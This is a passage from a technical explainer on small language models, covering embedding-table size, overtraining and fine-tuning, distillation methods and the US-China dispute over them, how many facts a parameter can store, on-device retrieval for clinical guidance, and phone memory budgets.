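The vocabulary also takes up a large share of a small model, because an embedding table stores a list of numbers for every token. At a width of 1,024, a table for the 151,000 tokens of Alibaba's Qwen3 would need 155 million parameters, about half of a 300-million-parameter model. The MNN team cut this vocabulary to 64,000 tokens, which would need 66 million parameters at the same width. The team kept the most frequent tokens and all the shorter pieces that the software combines to form them.

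Many models have a second table of the same size at the output, which they use to score each possible next token. Small models often use one table for both jobs. In a MobileLLM experiment with a model of about 135 million parameters, sharing the table removed 16 million parameters and lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points. Adding two layers more than recovered the lost accuracy, and the model was still smaller than with separate tables.

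By contrast, Google gave Gemma 4 E2B more parameters in its embedding tables than in the rest of its layers. The main embedding table has 400 million parameters, and further tables for the individual layers have 2.34 billion, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The layers' other calculations use 1.87 billion. The extra tables add little computation because the device looks up a few entries for each token instead of multiplying by the whole table. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, embeddings are less than 5% of the language model.

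### When longer training makes the result worse

More text almost always improves the base model, but people rarely use a base model without fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Ai2's OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on chat examples, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version was no better than the 1.5-trillion-token one. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", which is too strong a name for an effect of this size. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed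 no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones differed in more than the amount of text. To separate the two, the group trained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and brought the learning rate down to zero each time. It then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but eventually the damage outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Smaller fine-tuning steps did less damage, but they also limited what the model could learn. (Overtrained models can also lose more from quantisation.)

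Later work suggests that the number of tokens is only part of the cause. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the predictions of five language models at different points in training. The models became more sensitive to these changes when the learning rate fell. Because developers choose when the rate falls, the paper treats the fall as the cause. This may not be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, and the ones trained longer were still more fragile. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

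*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) points to a possible remedy in higher weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. In some cases a higher value made the base model worse at prediction but better after fine-tuning. In those cases, a developer who picked settings by pre-training loss alone would reject the model that performs better after fine-tuning.

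It is unclear how much this matters for current small models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) extrapolates from smaller models that a model with 1 billion parameters starts to lose its ability to learn new tasks after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. On that trend, the threshold for LFM3-1.7B would be about 3 trillion tokens, and Liquid AI trained it on seven times that many. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on more tokens per parameter generally gained less from further training on newer text. That pattern holds only if Llama 3.1 8B is excluded, and the models with the highest ratios were also the smallest, so size could explain it. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models, the advantage of long training shrank somewhat but did not disappear.

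LFM3 remained trainable, since Liquid AI's post-training turned it into a capable assistant. But the first stage of that post-training alone used 1.75 trillion tokens, which is more like continued pre-training than the light fine-tuning in the OLMo experiments. Any fragility would most affect customers who follow Liquid AI's advice to adapt the model with a short run on a single graphics processor. Fine-tuning earlier checkpoints of LFM3 in the same way would show whether the longer pre-training made the model harder to adapt. Outsiders can already run this test on the checkpoints of Ai2's Olmicro.

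## What do small models learn from large ones?

Each doubling of the training text improves a small model less than the one before. Developers can get more out of every token by using a stronger model as a teacher, which is called distillation. The small model, or student, can copy the teacher's probabilities, train on answers the teacher has written, or write its own answers for the teacher to score. Each method needs a different kind of access to the teacher, which gives companies that own a large model an advantage in making small ones. The United States and China are also in a dispute over this access.

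### What the whole distribution adds to the right word

In ordinary pre-training, the student learns from one correct token at a time. Suppose the training text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and only three words in the vocabulary could come last.

| Next word | Training text | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| sofa | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| moon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The ordinary loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. It depends only on the probability of "mat", so it would be the same if the student preferred "sofa" to "moon". Distillation compares the two distributions in full, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

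KL(T‖S) = sum over all words v of T(v) × ln(T(v)/S(v))

T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word v. Here "mat" adds nothing, "sofa" adds 0.68 and "moon" subtracts 0.10, so the divergence is 0.58. It is zero only if the two distributions match.

Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. With the text as the target, these differences are +0.40 for "mat", −0.05 for "sofa" and −0.35 for "moon". With the teacher as the target, they are 0, +0.30 and −0.30. Ordinary training therefore makes "sofa" less likely, even though it is a good ending, while distillation makes it more likely.

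Ordinary training would eventually reach the same result, because other sentences in the training text end with "sofa" and the updates average out. The teacher's predictions already reflect much of that averaging, so the student gets a less noisy target from each token. This may not be the whole explanation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list noise reduction as one of several theories and say researchers have not agreed on any of them.

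Google used this method for the smaller Gemma 2 models in 2024. The loss in *Gemma 2* (2024) is the sum of −T(v) × ln S(v), which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that the student cannot change. Developers can also mix the two targets:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × KL(T‖S)

At α = 0 this is ordinary training, and at α = 1 the student learns from the teacher alone.

### Three ways to use a teacher

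Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities corrects the noise in single-word targets, but it requires the teacher's score for every vocabulary entry at every position. Storing these scores for Gemma's 262,000-entry vocabulary, at two bytes each, takes about half a megabyte per token, or about 500 petabytes for a trillion tokens. Developers therefore run the teacher alongside the student or keep only a few of the scores, as Google did for Gemma 3 by sampling 256 entries per token. The standard method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

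Training a small model on the teacher's written answers needs only text, so it works through an ordinary chat interface and even when the two models have different vocabularies. The answers provide material that web text often lacks, such as full worked solutions to hard problems. Meta's MobileLLM-R1, a family of reasoning models with under a billion parameters, was trained partly on data from the company's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to VentureBeat. The training data totaled about 5 trillion tokens, compared with tens of trillions for similar models. The 950-million-parameter version scored 74.0 on a mathematics test, against 73.0 for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

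The weakness of this method is that the student learns only from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Once it writes something the teacher would not have written, it is in a situation its training did not cover and is more likely to go wrong again. Long answers make this worse. If a student has a 1% chance of straying at each token, it completes 37% of 100-token answers without straying, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers. Many of these departures are harmless, but a single one can make a chain of reasoning fail.

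On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the training text.

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, given everything the student had written up to that point.
3. Each token gets a score of ln T − ln S.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

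In the toy example, the student often ends the sentence with "moon". That word scores ln(0.05/0.35), or −1.95, while "sofa" scores +1.95. The student thus gets feedback on its own mistakes, so its errors compound less, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains.

The average score over the student's choices, with the sign reversed, is KL(S‖T), which is KL(T‖S) with the models swapped. KL(T‖S) is large when the student leaves out things the teacher would write, while KL(S‖T) is large when the student writes things the teacher would not. Minimizing KL(S‖T) suits a small model, which can't reproduce everything a large one might write and may do better to learn the teacher's most likely answers well.

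The most common version of this method, which also uses the fewest resources, needs only one probability from the teacher per token instead of the whole distribution. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that this saves a lot of memory and data transfer. But the teacher has to score text that another model wrote, so an interface that returns only replies is not enough. The two models also normally need a shared vocabulary, though *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) tackles distillation between model families that lack one.

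The method also corrects confident mistakes too weakly. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.50. The score is −0.68, but the update for that token is also proportional to 1 − 0.99, which shrinks it to about −0.007. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed that the standard method systematically weakens such updates, even where the teacher clearly disagrees. Their version compares the two probabilities for the token directly, which restores much of the lost signal.

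Developers mostly use on-policy distillation in post-training, but it can start earlier. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) has the student continue passages from its pre-training text and uses the teacher's probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step as feedback.

### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need a teacher model. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code the model wrote. In a common version, each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, with a weight of 0.25.

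This feedback is sparse, since a solution of several thousand tokens earns a single number, and the sensible steps in a failed attempt are penalized along with the bad ones. The model also has to succeed sometimes, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, all eight tries will fail 92% of the time, compared with 6% at a success rate of 30%. Small models start with lower success rates, so they have more to gain from training on a teacher's answers first.

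The two methods also fit together mathematically. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes on-policy distillation of whole answers as reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward. Software can therefore simply add the signals. The training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) takes the push that each token gets from the task reward and subtracts a scaled penalty wherever the student favoured the token more than the teacher did:

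push = push from task reward − β × (ln S − ln T)

β sets the teacher's influence. The teacher's part gives detailed guidance on every token but pulls the student towards the teacher's habits, including its mistakes. The task reward says little about individual tokens, but it can still favour a right answer where the teacher would have been wrong.

Two reports from 2025 compared distillation with reinforcement learning directly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba further trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's answers, with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition mathematics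 problems.

| Student | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's written answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | Starting point | 55.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Qwen3-8B | Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

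Distillation gave better results in both comparisons, and in Alibaba's experiment it took a tenth of the computation. But neither comparison counts the computation used to train the teacher. R1 had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and distillation lets smaller models benefit from that training without repeating it.

Alibaba also measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0%, which suggests it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On-policy distillation raised the share to 93.3%, but that is only one more problem on a 30-problem test, which is weak evidence that the teacher passed on new abilities.

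### When a better teacher gives a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, studied distillation in pre-training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their results fit this formula to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

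L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text, L_T is the teacher's, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. N is the student's parameter count and D is its number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

The formula adds the teacher's own loss to the student's error in imitating it. The last bracket, which resembles the Chinchilla formula, shrinks the imitation error as the student gets more parameters or text. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore has a lower loss but is harder to imitate, and beyond some point the student's total loss rises. The group calls this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training length mattered only through the loss they produced, so a small teacher trained for a long time could do as well as a large one with the same loss.

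Whether distillation is worth the computation depends on who has already paid for the teacher. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter student takes about 10 billion operations per token, and running a 30-billion-parameter teacher adds 60 billion. For the same total, ordinary training could give the student nearly seven times as much text. Busbridge and colleagues found that:

- If a suitable teacher exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain budget, which is lower for smaller students. With enough text or computation, ordinary training catches up.
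- If the developer has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, ordinary training gives a better result.
- If the developer has to pay for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

Liquid AI trained LFM3-1.7B on more than 40 times as much text as the longest run in Apple's study. With that much text, the study's formula probably favours ordinary training for such a small model. But the result applies only to pre-training loss, not to a teacher's worked solutions or on-policy scoring in post-training, where Alibaba measured its large gains.

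Loss also doesn't capture some of the benefit of a teacher within pre-training. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained teachers of four sizes on six amounts of text, 24 in all, and used each to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much the student's average accuracy on 15 tests improved over the same model trained without a teacher.

| Teacher's size | Trained on 30 billion tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion |
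|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

More training improved the 8-billion-parameter teacher but made it less useful for training the student. A teacher the same size as the student matched the larger teacher's best result. Even a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens helped a little, though it was smaller than the student and had been trained on less data.

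These gains are small, since a 4.3% improvement on the baseline accuracy of 40.1% is 1.7 percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best, which would produce some small positive results by chance. The decline with the largest teacher is more convincing, because it also appears in predictions on 11 other collections of text.

Lu and Liu agree with Apple's team that the teacher's loss alone predicts how much the teacher helps on text similar to the training data, but they found that it did not predict this on other text or on the tests. They also found that a mixture of the two targets generally beat the teacher's probabilities alone, while Apple's team saw no clear difference. The teacher with the lowest loss may not be the best, so a developer who wants a good assistant should try several teachers and judge them by the finished student.

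### The recipes of 2026

Meta's Muse Glimmer is the clearest recent example of a developer using all these methods together. The company released it in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. With 30 billion parameters, it is too large for a phone, but a version at about 4 bits per parameter takes up 17 GB and runs on a gaming graphics card or a high-end laptop. Its teacher was Muse Spark, a much larger Meta model. IT-Online reproduces Meta's account of the training:

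1. In pre-training, the student matched Muse Spark's output scores on a mix of data similar to the teacher's own.
2. In mid-training, it worked on longer texts with more examples of agents (models that carry out tasks with other software) and fuller written reasoning, along with ordinary data.
3. In post-training, Meta combined training on example answers with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, for general tasks, reasoning, coding and work as an agent.

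Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* compares Muse Glimmer with two models of similar size on 22 capability tests. Muse Glimmer scored higher than Gemma 4 31B on 19 of them and higher than Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on 12. Its largest leads were in using outside tools. On MCP Atlas, it scored 75.5, against 54.2 for Gemma and 62.5 for Qwen. On GPQA Diamond, it scored lowest of the three, with 83.5 against 85.7 and 84.2. These results are consistent with training that focused on agents. But Meta did not publish a version trained without the teacher model, Muse Spark, so the teacher's contribution can't be measured from these scores.

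Google has disclosed less about Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not mention distillation, but it describes pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. Google used distillation at both stages for Gemma 3, and followed it with reinforcement learning that included rewards for correct mathematics and working code. The Gemma 4 models therefore probably had a teacher too, but Google has not named one or said which model sizes had one.

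### Who can get a teacher

Progress in small models thus depends partly on access to large ones. A company with its own large model can use every form of distillation. Muse Spark, for example, is available to outsiders only through Meta's paid interface, as Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, points out, so they can use Muse Glimmer but cannot repeat its training. Developers without a large model can download an open one and read its probabilities, if they have the hardware and the licence allows it. With a closed model, they usually get only its written answers. (A student can also take on the teacher's biases, which makes its origin relevant to an audit.)

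Small models don't depend entirely on strong teachers. Lu and Liu's results suggest that an old or modest teacher can still help, and reinforcement learning needs only problems with checkable answers. But the Qwen3 comparison suggests that losing access to a strong teacher would leave a developer needing much more computation, which is a problem for those who have little.

In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation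 as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one reason among several.

The technical evidence does not settle which of them is right, but it gives some reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the progress. A company that can only query a closed American model cannot use probability matching or standard on-policy distillation. It can collect worked solutions, which DeepSeek's experiment showed to be very valuable, and it can use the American model to grade its own model's answers. But it still has to build a large model capable of learning from those solutions and grades. The lag has also not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025 and a month longer in early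 2026.

Any American contribution to small models is probably less direct than to large ones. Alibaba used its larger Qwen3 models as teachers for the small ones, so anything the small models learned from American systems would mostly have come through a large Chinese model. Cutting off Chinese access to American models would then slow the next generation of teachers, but developers could still train small models using the large open models they have already downloaded.

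## What does a small model lose?

Better training text and strong teacher models have made small models much better at mathematics and coding, but have done little to improve their recall of facts. A model can learn a skill once, as a procedure, and reuse it, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately.

There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A table of all the answers would take up about 1.1 MB, at roughly 11 bits per answer, but anyone who knows how to carry digits can do without it. A table of the founding years of a million institutions would take up about the same space. If an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, its founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because 9 bits can distinguish 512 possibilities. No procedure can replace this second table, because one institution's founding year is almost no help in working out another's.

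### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models* using invented people, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random and put these details into a short biography. A city chosen from 200 carries 7.6 bits, and a date chosen from 67,200 carries 16.0. Each person's details, including the pronoun, total 47.6 bits.

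The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies, then measured the probability each model gave to the right details. A model that gives the right value a probability of p still lacks −log₂ p bits of it. For instance, if it gives the right city a probability of one half, it lacks one bit and holds the other 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. The total held across all the people peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about what they had stored.

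For a model with 3 billion parameters, the sum is:

- 3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits
- 6 billion ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes, or 750 MB

That would hold the details of about 126 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store.

The same experiments suggest why real models of that size don't know all of Wikipedia. A model had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures it stored about 1 bit. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although a special token at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Quantising the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but at 4 bits it fell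 to 0.7 bits per parameter, or about 260 MB for the 3-billion-parameter model. A real model also needs some of its parameters for grammar and skills.

A different method gives a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. To measure how much a model had memorised, the researchers took the total information in the strings and subtracted the bits still needed to encode them using the model. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

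The two figures differ partly because they count different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained from its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. Estimates also depend on the training set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to another family of small models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. For 3 billion parameters, the estimates run from about 300 MB to 1.35 GB. All are extrapolated from much smaller models. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant here because it measures facts that a model can use.

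Small models might still be able to store more knowledge. A 16-bit weight that holds 2 bits of knowledge has a lot of room left in principle, and better training might fill some of it. Tests of real models are needed to show whether developers have managed this.

### Recall follows size

The largest such test is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, from April 2026, which put 1,400 factual questions to open and closed models. It sorts the questions into seven equal tiers of obscurity, according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, which a model with 0.5 billion parameters could name. Tier 3 includes the founding year of Hunan Normal University, which a model with 32 billion parameters could give and one with 7.6 billion could not. None of the six could answer the questions in tier 7, such as where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in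 northern Russia, ends.

Across 89 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size. A later version of the paper gives the line as

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 3 billion parameters should therefore answer about 32% of the questions, and one the size of GLM 5.2, with 744 billion, about 70%. The losses begin well before the facts become truly obscure. On tier 3, models with under a billion parameters score close to zero, while the best of the largest open models reach 97%.

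The straight line is partly a result of the design, which used models of different sizes to define the tiers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern without tiers. They asked 16 open models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used software to check each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier. The quality of the references rose with the logarithms of the model's size and the number of publications on the topic. Together, these two variables explained 60% of the variation.

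Citation accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.22 with each tenfold increase in parameters within Meta's Llama family, and by about 0.08 with each tenfold increase in a topic's publications across all the model families. At those rates, a model a tenth of the size needs a topic with several hundred times as many publications to do equally well. A small model may therefore invent most of its references on a narrow subject even if it cites fairly accurately on a popular one.

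How often text mentions a subject only roughly predicts which questions about it a model can answer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models were much better at naming prominent institutions and places than at giving their founding years. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened.

### Newer models do not recall more

To see whether recall had improved over time, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fitted the scores of 96 open models to

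accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × months

where c is the monthly change at a fixed size. The result was −0.0010, with a 95% interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008. That is a fall of about one percentage point a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If factual recall followed the densing law, c would be about +0.0117, a gain of 14 points a year.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the study with its published code and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring, which deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This undisclosed floor helped small models most. Without it, the average score for models with under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for those with over 500 billion fell only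 from 0.57 to 0.51. The share of variation in scores explained by model size also fell, from 92% to 82%.

The second problem was that 131 of the questions, or 9.4%, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. In about a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, the scientist had the same name as another well-cited researcher. One question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, had an outdated answer. Correcting both problems cut the study's most publicised estimate, the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the new figure either, and take the large change as evidence that the method is unreliable for the biggest closed models.

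The time-trend result held in every check they made, with c staying within 0.004 of zero. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the versions that reason before answering, left out the open models that had defined the tiers, and scored with and without the floor. However, they object to the paper's claim to have "falsified" the densing law, because the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

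The revised paper drops 89 ambiguous questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. With 100 open models, it estimates c at +0.0013, with an interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. The middle estimate is equivalent to making a model 27% larger each year, and the top of the interval to 84% larger. The densing law implies making it 11 times as large each year. Recall could therefore be improving slowly. The new scoring could also miss some knowledge, because it counts a refusal as not knowing the answer, so a cautious model scores lower than one that guesses well.

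Scores on other tests have risen much faster at a fixed size, according to the revised paper:

| Test | Open models compared | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

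Benjamin and Lawrence note that scores on HumanEval, the programming test, have also improved among models of the same size. The scores in the table come from developers, and leaked questions may have inflated some of the gains. The order is still what one would expect if training has improved reasoning much more than memory. A phone-sized model of 2026 can solve problems that were too hard for much larger models a few years earlier, but it probably stores about as many rare facts as a 2023 model of the same size.

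### Facts that are missing, and facts that do not come out

A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test, but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models reasoned first, the failures fell to 11–12%. As models get smaller, more of their errors come from facts they never stored.

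Reasoning before answering should therefore help a small model only up to a point. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that less capable models gained more from it, but its example of a less capable model has 32 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoning raised the score in 18 of 30 comparisons, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 percentage points. It helped most on the middle tiers and not at all on the most obscure one.

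Missing knowledge does more harm when a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer a question from the three hardest tiers correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89–97% of the time. Not all small models do this. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did so 98–99% of the time, but the later GPT-5 mini and nano models did so only 3–4% of the time. Training can evidently teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, even if it can't supply the fact.

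### Why a mixture of experts remembers more

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, but it can store facts in any of its experts and uses different experts for different questions. How much it can remember should therefore depend on its total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter, counting all of them, than an ordinary model, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

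Tests of real models support this. In the first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in recall among these models, and active parameters explained 51%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this exaggerates the difference, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range. They found that the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters. But they also found that a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, recalls facts like an ordinary model with 600 billion parameters rather than one with 37 billion.

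This makes the design attractive for laptops with plenty of memory, but not for most phones. The fitted line predicts that Liquid AI's LFM2.5-24B-A2B would answer 29% of the questions if only its 2 billion active parameters are counted, and 46% if all 24 billion are.

### Looking facts up instead

Another remedy is to keep the facts outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits a collection of documents into passages and uses a small model, the retriever, to turn each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. The language model then only has to read and apply the facts. If the documents are stored on the device along with the models, the question never leaves it.

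In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested a system of this kind for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable. It runs on an Android device and searches 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents, which take up about 275 MB. A 300-million-parameter retriever selects three passages, and Gemma 4 E4B, quantised to 4 bits, writes an answer with citations. The system is a research prototype that midwives have not used in practice, and language models graded most of the results.

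The retriever did well for its size. On 3,185 clinical queries, it ranked third of seven by the share of retrieved passages that were useful, ahead of one cloud system and within about 8 points of the best. But its top three passages included a complete, specific one for only 70.4% of queries. The best cloud retriever reached only 75.3%, so a larger retriever would not have solved the problem.

The retrieved passages did not improve the answers on average. On 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, the system's answers contained 27.9% of the key facts that experts had listed, compared with 32.8% when the same model answered without retrieval. Quantisation did not lower the score, since the 16-bit version included 32.0% without retrieval. This suggests that the large loss of capacity at 4 bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments need not appear when a model isn't storing as much knowledge as it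 can hold.

The retriever may be more at fault than Ren suggests. Ren considers on-device retrieval "essentially solved" and mostly blames how the small model uses the passages, but only about 40% of the passages retrieved for the Kenyan cases were useful, compared with 78% on the main retrieval test. When Gemma 4 E4B received good passages, it contradicted them or added unsupported claims in 3.3% of answers, about the same as the 3.7% for a model with 397 billion parameters, although the checking method misses some errors. Retrieval hurt larger models even more than the small one, perhaps because mediocre passages distracted them from better knowledge of their own.

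Two nearly identical questions show how much the answer depends on which passages the retriever finds. One asked how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea". The retriever found a section on treatment, and the answer named several suitable drugs and a full set of tests. The other question described the same patient but used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". The collection still contained the right text, but the top three passages included a definition and a student exercise, and the answer was only that "an antiemetic will be given".

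Software can't easily catch such failures by checking how closely a passage matches the question. The strictest cutoff Ren tried discarded three-quarters of the good passages, and most of the passages it kept were still not specific enough. Better documents and rewording the question to match them may help more, but Ren has not yet tested either. Larger models did better without retrieval. Those with around 30 billion parameters included up to about 47% of the key facts, and a smaller share of their answers were harmful.

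## How does a model fit into a phone's memory?

A phone with 12 GB of memory can't give all of it to a language model. On a 12 GB iPhone, an app has about 6 GB for the model, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a launch post from PrismML, which makes heavily compressed models. Yao Yuan, co-chief scientist of ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models with OpenBMB, gives a higher figure of up to about 8 GB in *对话面壁智能姚远* (辛, 2026). But *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步* (雁秋, 2026) points out that this assumes the model gets all the memory the operating system leaves free. Several apps usually run in the background, so 6 GB is the safer number to plan with.

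The weights, the key-value cache and the intermediate results of the current calculation all have to fit in the phone's available memory. The difference between 6 and 8 GB can determine whether a model runs. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 7.65 GB for the quantised weights of the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.28 GB for the cache of a 32,000-token text. Together they would just about fit in 8 GB but not in 6 GB. Gemma 4 E4B needs about 2.4 GB in all, so it fits in either.

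### The memory that a long text takes up

A model uses the earlier text through a step called attention. In each layer, every token gets a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. The newest token also gets a query. The layer compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query well. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recalculating them for each new token. The size of the cache is

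bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. For a model with 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number:

- per token: 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes
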